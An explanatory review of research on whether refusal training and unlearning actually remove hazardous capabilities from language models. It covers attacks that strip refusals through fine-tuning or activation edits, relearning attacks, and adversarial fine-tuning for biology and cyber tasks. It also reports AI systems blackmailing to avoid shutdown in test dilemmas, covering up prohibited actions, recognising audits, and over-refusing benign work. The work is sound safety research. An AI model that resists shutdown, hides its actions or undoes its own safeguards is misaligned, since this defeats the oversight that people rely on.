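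To see how serious this is, Deeb and Roger tried to build a model that hides individual facts. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers, which kept the knowledge there intact, and ran gradient difference on the second half. The model had to forget some people's birthdays while remembering others of the same kind, which should have forced it to treat each person separately.

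The edit lowered accuracy to 35% on the birthdays it was meant to hide and left it at 82% on the others. Training on T quickly brought accuracy on the hidden birthdays back to 83%, so the test detected knowledge that was certainly still in the model. Hiding the birthdays took an extensive search for settings and many failed runs, which suggests that ordinary unlearning seldom hides facts this selectively by accident. But the experiment used the same edit to the same layers for every birthday. Deeb and Roger expect that their test could fail if an edit hid each fact in different layers, and they did not build such a model.

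## Does refusal training change what a model can do?

Developers use refusal training to change what a model is willing to do, not what it is able to do. An ordinary capability test mixes the two, because a refusal earns no marks. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, then

score = (1 − r) · a

Suppose a base model answers every question on a test and gets 60% right. After refusal training, it declines 70% of the questions and gets 60% of the rest right. Its score drops to 0.3 × 60% = 18%, even if it could still answer as many questions correctly as before.

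Dividing the score by 1 − r doesn't reliably correct for refusals, because models don't refuse at random. Suppose a test has 50 mild questions, of which the base model gets 40 right, and 50 hazardous ones, of which it gets 20 right. Refusal training makes the model decline every hazardous question and changes nothing else. The score falls from 60% to 40%, while accuracy on the questions the model answers rises from 60% to 80%. A tester who compares the two models only on the 50 questions that both answered will correctly find no change, but will learn nothing about the hazardous ones.

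*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 on a test that asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, because it refused to answer. Human experts score about 20%. After further training that removed its refusals and also made it better at biology, the model did better than the experts. It refused much less on the paper's other biology tests, whose questions are not openly harmful.

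Safeguards outside the weights can lower a score too. Anthropic offers the same model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1 and to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because its cybersecurity safeguards reacted to tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. The two have identical weights, so the difference can't reflect any lost ability. With the earlier Fable 5, a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model, and users mistakenly complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent.

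### How deep does refusal go?

The idea that fine-tuning mostly hides abilities comes partly from experiments on very small models. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used artificial tasks, such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string, so that they knew exactly which ability a model had learned. One model, trained almost entirely on counting a single letter, was 99.9% accurate. After they fine-tuned it to count a different letter, its accuracy rose from about 5% to 100% on the new letter and fell to about 9% on the old one.

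Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning had mostly added a thin layer, which they called a wrapper, on top of the model's original ability. A little further training brought the ability back, although testing the model only before and after fine-tuning would have suggested that the ability was gone.

The new skill could also be shallower than its score suggested. In some runs, every fine-tuning example contained a pattern that let the model find the right answer without properly counting the new letter. The model then scored 100% on strings with the pattern and about 2% on strings without it. Something similar could happen in refusal training if the harmful requests in the training data all share a style or a set of keywords. The model would then refuse requests that look like the training data but answer the same requests put another way.

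Experiments on refusals in large models soon pointed in the same direction as the letter-counting results, though the tasks are very different. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Ten examples are too few to teach the refused answers, so the model must already have been able to produce them. Fine-tuning on common harmless datasets also weakened the refusals, though less.

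Two papers from 2024 suggest why so little training is enough. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusal training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. If a reply began with something other than a refusal, the model tended to go on to help. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open chat models depended on one direction in the activations. Removing that direction made the models rarely refuse harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones.

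Both findings are consistent with refusal training being a wrapper, since neither an opening phrase nor a single direction can contain the answers a model refuses to give. But the findings describe models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models such as Beam learn to reason about a request before they reply, and their refusals may depend on more than an opening phrase.

Alongside their work on unlearning, Che and colleagues ran a second experiment to test how well such refusals withstand attacks. They used nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by other developers. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, including several designed to resist jailbreaks, and the ninth was trained to comply with everything. They used the same families of attack as before, and an automatic grader scored how far each model complied with harmful requests.

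All the refusal-trained models were vulnerable to attacks that changed the model, and fine-tuning usually worked better than the best prompt. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation in the attacks' success, compared with 89% in the unlearning experiment. The higher figure means little, because nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways. Nine models were also too few to show whether the success of attacks that change the model reliably correlates with the success of attacks that only change the prompt.

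This experiment measured compliance, whereas the unlearning experiment measured accuracy on biology questions. The compliance results therefore show that refusals are easy to undo, but not how much the models knew about the subjects they had refused to discuss.

### Versions trained without refusals

To measure ability without interference from refusals, developers test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse or has had its refusals removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the company's tests of that model. Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, some with broad safety training and some with the harmlessness training removed, as well as the final candidate for release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also lists helpful-only versions among the methods in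 a developer's tests of advanced biological research.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, for a similar purpose. Anthropic ran its main risk tests on this version and judged that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. If Anthropic had tested only Fable 5.1, blocked answers would have lowered the scores, and the tests would have measured the model and its safeguards together. Mythos 5.1 still has some safeguards, though, so it isn't a pure helpful-only model. Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the next version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

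A helpful-only version matters more when the released model refuses more of the test. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for their biology tests. For cybersecurity they used the released version, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. Even if it could have solved every task it refused, its score would have risen by at most 0.7 percentage points.

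They also made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss-120b, using reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests. It refused close to 0% of them and kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If either training the model to refuse or removing the refusals had seriously damaged its general abilities, those scores would probably have changed.

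A gap between a helpful-only model and the released one can still reflect more than refusal. If the developer made the helpful-only model by leaving out the harmlessness training, that training may have changed how the released model reasons or writes. If the developer instead trained the refusals away afterwards, rewarding the helpful-only model for complying may also have taught it to answer dangerous questions more thoroughly. Snapshots from different points in training also differ in other ways.

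A developer can estimate these side effects with questions that neither version refuses. In an invented example, the helpful-only version scores 55% on hazardous biology and 72% on ordinary biology, while the released model scores 10% and 70%. The released model therefore scores 45 points lower on the hazardous questions and 2 points lower on the ordinary ones. If the side effects are equally large on both sets, refusals account for about 43 of the 45 points. A sham edit, with the same amount of reinforcement learning but rewards unrelated to refusal, would help test that assumption.

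### OpenAI's worst-case test

Removing refusals shows what a model can already do. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it to be better at causing harm. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate how capable of harm such a person could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

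For biology, they continued the model's reinforcement learning with a web browser, training it on the data for removing refusals and on public and internal biology datasets, including WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

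The comparison models were o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, defined in its safety policy as the level at which a model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. A fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b that did no better than o3 would therefore probably be below that level too.

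In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, but lower on the other internal tests. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that skill.

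In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss-120b scored higher than o3. None of the models could complete the simulated attacks on whole networks without hints. In 74% of attempts, the fine-tuned model didn't try to use its browser.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. In the cybersecurity tests, the original gpt-oss-120b had never refused, and the browser rarely helped. This difference between the two subjects supports their explanation, although the training data also differed.

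Testing the released model, the helpful-only version and the fully fine-tuned version helps separate changes in willingness from changes in ability. The helpful-only version is mostly just more willing to answer than the released model. Full fine-tuning also adds new knowledge, practice and tools, so the final score estimates what an attacker could build but reveals little about what refusal training had hidden.

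Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing models. This makes gpt-oss-120b look stronger relative to them than it was, so the comparison errs on the side of caution about whether its release would add to the danger. It is less cautious about how capable an attacker could make any open-weight model. The researchers also say they may have underestimated gpt-oss-120b itself, because their datasets were small, their tools were simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

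To see how much that filtering mattered, they gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose training data included about twice as much biology. The two models did about equally well in biology. Without the anti-refusal training, a difference in how readily the models refused could have hidden an effect of the filtering or been mistaken for one. But the comparison covers only two models, and they differ in much besides their biology data.

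OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High capability in either field. OpenAI then released the model. That conclusion applies to one model and the training methods of mid-2025, and attackers have had more than a year to improve their methods since then.

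### Does safety training carry over to other situations?

Some safety training is supposed to change a model's general behavior rather than make it decline particular requests. The tester must then check whether the change extends to situations unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with fictional dilemmas in which a model acts on its own and can reach its goal by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

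They fine-tuned copies of the model on different data and repeated the test.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices and better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

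The last two edits did equally well on this test. Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that put the model in a much wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on advice did best of the models compared, although its training data contained only conversations and no cases in which the model itself had to act.

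Training a model on near-copies of a test also makes the test less useful, because a good score is then only weak evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, where it hardly ever chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

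The advice data worked largely because of how Claude had written the answers. In the last step, Claude compared each answer with the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the researchers left out that step, the trained model made the wrong choice 19% of the time, only slightly less often than the original model, at 22%. This version works much like a sham edit, since it kept the same kind of conversation and most of the procedure. Fine-tuning on advice was evidently not enough without good reasoning in the answers.

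In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefit of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

An audit of this kind can't serve as a control task. Subtracting the change on other tasks makes sense for unlearning, where such a change usually means damage, but here the edit is partly meant to change behaviour in other situations. Suppose two edits both lower wrong choices on the test from 22% to 1%, but only one also lowers misbehaviour in the audit, from 10% to 4%. Subtracting the audit change would give −15 points for that edit and −21 for the other, making the better edit look worse. The tester should report the two changes separately and compare each with the change in an unedited or sham-edited model.

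Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who leads research at Anthropic on what happens inside its models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions.

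The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared many kinds of training and found a few that carried over to their audit, while the obvious approach did not. Lindsey judges how models behave across a far wider range of situations, including real use, which no audit covers completely. The experiment gives better evidence about which training data works best, because the models it compares differ in little else. Incidents in real use can't show which part of the training was at fault, since nobody has a copy of the same model with only that part changed, but they are better evidence about whether the result is good enough.

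Training against a test can improve a model's behaviour beyond that test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for several benchmarks may have made it harder to succeed by learning the peculiarities of one.

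The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on documents about different statements of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. So a developer who finds that an edit generalises well in one model can't assume it will in another.

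Audits have a further problem if the model recognises them. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own analysis found internal signs of this recognition in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The analysis also linked the signs in Mythos 5.2 to a choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

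An edit can distort a before-after comparison by making the model better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If an edit raises the share of audit tests that the model recognises from 35% to 65%, misbehaviour in the audit falls from 6.5% to 3.5%, even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed.

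## Has any method been shown to remove a capability?

No study has shown that an edit removes a hazardous capability from a large, already trained model. The best evidence that a capability is absent comes from models that never learned the hazardous material and from small models that researchers rebuilt with fresh weights. Methods that adjust the existing weights have become harder to undo, but the tests run on them can't rule out that the knowledge is still there.

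### Leaving the text out from the start

A developer who filters hazardous text out of the training data has nothing to remove afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* tests this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list drawn from 24,453 hazardous biology documents. A strict version drops every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. A milder version uses a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to keep in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

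The control is an unfiltered model with the same architecture and number of training tokens. Both models start from random weights, with no capabilities, so the difference between their final scores serves as the BACI contrast. The control tasks included school and college biology, which is close to the target, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

WMDP's biology questions were a poor measure for these models because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, close to the roughly 50% at which the researchers stopped training the unfiltered model. They also scored the models on the answer text for 1,076 questions, without showing them the options. The filtered models did no better than guessing on these questions.

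The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the hazardous documents, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by later edits. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid representation rerouting in an unfiltered model.

This training teaches a filtered model the subject for the first time, so the test measures how long learning takes, not relearning. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred can easily run thousands more. They suspect that collecting good hazardous text would be harder than running the training.

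Some of what a model gains in such training may not be knowledge. The researchers had Claude rewrite the hazardous documents with false biology, hoping to mislead the model, but fine-tuning on the false versions often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions. A relearning test on WMDP could therefore use false documents as a control, because any gain they produce can't come from true facts.

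The study's main statistical weakness is that its margins of error cover four fine-tuning attacks on each model, but not differences between models trained with the same filter. Luck in training still seems an unlikely explanation for the results, because both filters worked.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained with it. The researchers suggest this difference arises because a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen but can be rude without them.

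### Distilling into fresh weights

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each next token. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppress an ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then use the edited model as the teacher for a student that starts with random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which show little of the suppressed ability.

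One of their experiments also shows why matching outputs isn't enough. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a retain-only model on the English text alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the retain-only model on both languages. One started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, and both ended up matching the retain-only model's outputs almost perfectly.

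The researchers then trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The student with the bilingual model's weights learned it quickly, while the student with fresh weights was about as slow as the retain-only model. Arithmetic gave the same result, with multiplication and division as the unwanted ability. An edited model can therefore give nearly the same outputs as a retain-only model and still have the ability.

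This comparison meets the main requirements of a BACI design. It includes a model that was never taught the broad skill being tested, and such a model is usually very hard to build. The researchers also tried several learning rates and reported the most successful attack. But English and Korean are much easier to separate than ordinary and hazardous biology.

When the teachers were models edited with real unlearning methods, the students relearned more slowly than the edited models, in some cases almost as slowly as the retain-only model. How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In arithmetic, the teacher edited with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted problems. A teacher edited with a method that flattens the model's predictions on unwanted material had 80% and 1.3%, and its student resisted relearning better.

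Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model and repairing it by distillation:

w_start = (1 − α) · w_edited + α · β · N

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the edited model to discard. The edited model is unchanged when α = 0 and completely replaced when α = β = 1. Raising α slowed relearning but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and the method used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for that retraining. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

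The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a finished model with about two billion parameters. With α = 0.25, the model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between the two. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. They had no retain-only Gemma for comparison, so the slower relearning doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

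### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A developer can also decide in advance where a model will store what it learns about a subject. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking weight updates during training, so that examples of the unwanted subject change only a designated part of the network. The developer later deletes that part.

Anthropic researchers developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of every layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only that part. The researchers switched the biology part off while training on a sample of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without it. The remaining text trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the biology part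 to zero.

They then fine-tuned this model and several others on an equal mix of biology and other text, until each predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model | Steps needed | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Edited with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 325 | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment filtered out | 350 | 92 million |
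| Biology part deleted | 350 | 92 million |

Part of the last model's slowness may come from being weaker overall, because the method wastes about 5% of the compute and leaves the model slightly worse at other subjects. When Shilov and colleagues compared the model with less-trained filtered models that were equally weak on other subjects, its advantage over the milder filter disappeared late in fine-tuning. The deleted part still seems to have held most of the biology, since RMU's effect vanished after 50 steps.

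The method's main attraction is that it tolerates labelling errors. In a smaller test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Little Spanish remained because the unlabelled text had mostly updated the part of the model already reserved for Spanish. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but that range is too small to extrapolate safely to hundreds of billions. The models were also too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so all the evidence comes from how well they predict text.

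Filtering and gradient routing both require training a model from scratch. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapt the idea to mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The researchers add eight experts per layer, copied from the existing experts to which the router sends hazardous text unusually often. They then train the model so that hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs without them. After training, they remove the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to whatever hazardous knowledge remains.

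Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters, scored 83.2% on hazardous biology before the edit and 32.4% after it. Putting the new experts back raised the score to 80.8%, so they clearly held much of what the model needed. The MMLU drop of less than 3 points reported in the abstract is the difference between the edited model with and without the new experts. MMLU fell further from the original model's score, from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health.

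The study includes a good sham edit on another model, Intern-S2. After the new experts had taken on the hazardous material, the model scored 79.4% on hazardous biology. Removing the same number of original experts at random left the score at 78.9%, averaged over five tries, while removing the new ones lowered it to 64.3%, so the effect depended on which experts were removed. But at 64.3%, the model still had about two-thirds of the original model's lead over guessing. The RMU step lowered the score the rest of the way, to 29.6%, and RMU is easy to undo.

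Jin and colleagues also gave each model 250 million tokens of ordinary training with no life-science text. Qwen3.5's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with a rise from 44.1% to 78.3% for a version edited with RMU alone. Intern-S2's score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%. The comparison is uneven because they trained their model with the new experts attached and then removed them, along with any hazardous updates the experts had absorbed. The public version doesn't include those experts, so further training by someone who downloads it would change the remaining weights. The result shows that a company can keep training its own model this way, but it doesn't measure how well the released model resists an attacker.

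### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) is meant to prevent relearning. During the edit, the developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, adjusts the weights to make that attack less effective, and repeats this many times. But the developer can simulate only some attacks, and a real attacker may use a different one.

In tests by Che and colleagues, TAR left the model barely able to write. *Deep Ignorance* cites another study, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its own comparison because it was expensive and delicate. It instead used a similar method that disturbs the model's activations during training rather than simulating changes to its weights. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the effects of that method too.

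Other methods, such as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), look for weights where small changes hardly affect what the model does. Lee and colleagues tested SAM and representation noising, another method designed to resist fine-tuning, and found that both lost much of their effect as the relearning attacks grew stronger. A claim that a method resists relearning therefore needs results from several amounts of retraining, because the method can appear to work after 40 steps and fail after 500.

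Some papers use "robust" for a different property. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) shows that its method stays stable when the forget set is four times as large or when the method is applied four times in a row. That is useful to a company handling repeated deletion requests, but neither result implies that the method resists relearning.

### Choosing changes that are slow to reverse

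Minor Component Unlearning, or MCU, starts from an explanation of why relearning is so quick. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly in thousands of others, the minor components. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations in the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. A simplified, linear model of training gives the share reversed in one direction as

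share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · v · n)

where v is the variance in that direction, n the number of relearning steps, and c a constant. Suppose ten steps reverse 90% of the change in a dominant direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps would reverse about 2%, and reaching 90% would take a thousand steps.

MCU therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which shifts the edit towards the minor ones. It is used with CIR, an earlier technique that removes common directions from each weight update. The researchers used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the rest. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. The basic edit, MLP Breaking, pushes certain layers' outputs away from their old values when the model processes hazardous text.

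| Edit | Cybersecurity after relearning | Biology after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original score, no relearning) | 57.6 | 64.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 |
| With CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 |
| With CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 |
| With CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 |

Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU helped much less without it. In cybersecurity, SAM did better than MCU. With both CIR and MCU, MMLU accuracy fell only slightly after the cybersecurity edit, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

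The table is hard to interpret because the edits had lowered scores by different amounts before relearning began. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved a version after every pass, attacked each one, and compared versions whose scores were nearly equal before relearning. In cybersecurity, two versions that started at 23.6% and 23.9% reached 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. In biology, versions that started at 23.2% and 22.8% reached 29.6% without MCU and 25.4% with it.

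This is a fairer comparison, but the test sets are tiny. The researchers used 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions and held back a fifth of each for testing, or about 41 and 29. MCU's advantage is equivalent to between two and three questions in cybersecurity and about one in biology. They score the probability of the right answer rather than counting right answers, which reduces the noise somewhat. As a control, they also removed random directions instead of the dominant ones. The scores after relearning were 37.6% and 29.7%, almost the same as with CIR alone, which supports their explanation.

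The study has no retain-only model as a control, but that matters little for the biology result. After relearning, the model scored 26.4%, barely above guessing, so there was almost no gain to explain.

A bigger concern is that the method may pass this test without removing anything. Deeb and Roger warned that their test could miss facts that an edit hides separately. MCU may hide facts this way if, as Xiao and colleagues say, the minor directions hold details specific to each example. The model still scored only 28.7% in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology after a stronger attack, which trained it to reproduce the original model's activations. But that attack also used only the 80% of facts in the training set, so it could miss the same hidden facts. Even if the answers remain in the weights, MCU is valuable because an attacker who doesn't know them would still find them hard to recover.

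### Looking where the knowledge lies

All these tests infer from a model's behaviour whether its weights still hold something. *LACUNA* offers a more direct check. It taught OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. It split the people into six groups, three to forget and three to retain. Most of the model's weights were open to training, but each group's data could update only its own random 5% of them. The researchers therefore know which weights learned the details to be removed.

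They could then measure whether an unlearning method changes the right weights by calculating the chance that a weight holding forget-set data shows more of the expected change than a weight that doesn't. An edit that ignores location would score 0.5. SimNPO, the best ordinary method at suppressing email addresses in the smaller model, scored only 0.515. An "oracle" method, which used plain gradient difference but could change only the forget-set weights, scored 0.915.

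A low score doesn't prove that the data survived, since an edit that changes weights throughout the model also changes the ones that store the data. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the edited models on other people's details, then asked 200 times about each person whose data was meant to be forgotten. The oracle method leaked the fewest email addresses. SimNPO leaked more, and two methods that try to locate knowledge before editing leaked many. But for phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO resisted extraction as well as the oracle did.

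In the larger model, SimNPO and the oracle leaked largely the same people's addresses. The researchers suggest that some data is harder to unlearn. Those addresses may also be easy to guess from the person's name, and asking a model that never saw the addresses would distinguish the two explanations. Developers can't use the oracle method because they don't know where an ordinary model stores its facts. But the oracle's success suggests that finding the right weights is a large part of the problem.

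### Knowledge from outside the weights

Even perfect removal from the weights doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. Its filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding representation rerouting largely prevented this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

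Whether this matters depends on what the attacker can find. If a search tool returns the hazardous passage, the attacker could have read it without the model, although the model may still help explain or apply it. A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from this by filtering the model and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

Removing something from a deployed product therefore takes more than editing the model. Xu and colleagues list document collections, search indexes, caches and an agent's long-term memory as places where information can persist or return. They recommend testing every route by which the information could reach the user, and repeating the tests after later updates. For example, an agent may have saved a summary of a dangerous protocol before the edit and read it afterwards. Comparing only the model before and after the edit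 would miss that summary, so the tester should also compare the whole product, with its search tools and memory switched on.

### How the candidates compare

The table gives the main control in each study and the most relearning that the method withstood.

| Method | Main control | Relearning withstood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | Unfiltered model of the same size | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Strong evidence that the model never learned most of the material |
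| Distilling into fresh weights | Retain-only model | 500 steps, in some cases almost as slowly as the control | Good evidence of removal in very small models; only slower relearning in Gemma-2-2B |
| Gradient routing | Filtered and unfiltered models | 350 steps, 92 million biology tokens | About as good as filtering, in models of up to 254 million parameters |
| Removable experts | Random experts removed | 250 million tokens of ordinary training, with the new experts attached | Moves part of the knowledge and suppresses the rest |
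| TAR and its relatives | Unprotected or base model | Little, or only with severe damage to writing | No convincing evidence of removal |
| MCU with CIR | Same edit without MCU; random directions removed | 100 passes through related facts | Harder to relearn, but removal unproven |
| Editing known weights in *LACUNA* | Edits without the known locations | Fine-tuning on other people's details, with few leaks | Promising, but only where researchers planted the data |

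## How should a full study be run, and how much data does it need?

Testing one edited model on a thousand questions measures that model well, but it provides only one replicate of the edit. If the developer repeated the edit with another random seed, the score would be somewhat different, and the thousand answers can't be used to estimate how different. Counting those answers as a thousand replicates of the edit would be pseudoreplication.

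### How many models and how many questions?

Suppose a developer repeats an edit to make m models and puts n questions to each. The variance of the average score is

variance = B/m + Q/(mn)

B is the variance between the models' true scores, and Q is the variance of the marks on individual questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, Q = p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. The standard error is the square root of the full variance expression.

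Take 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 30%, and true scores that vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. Then B = 0.04² = 0.0016 and Q = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which gives

one model: √(0.0016 + 0.21/1,000) = 4.3 points

three models: √(0.0016/3 + 0.21/3,000) = 2.5 points

Asking the single model 10,000 questions would lower its standard error only from 4.3 to 4.0 points. A tester who left B out would report a standard error of 1.4 points, about a third of the real uncertainty.

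Three models are still very few, because the tester also has to estimate the spread between seeds from them. A 95% confidence interval therefore extends 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of the usual two. With three models, that is about 11 points to each side, compared with about 3 points for an interval from ten models.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured these variances for refusal training. They took 75 base models with one billion parameters, three for each of 25 mixtures of training data. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, and sent the resulting 150 models about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. The share of replies that weren't refusals had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between base models trained on the same data, and 2.1 points between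 repeats of the safety training. Randomness in sampling the replies added only 0.15 points. An estimate of the average for a training mixture therefore had a standard error of 3.44 points when it came from one model, and 1.99 points when it came from three base models, each safety-trained once.

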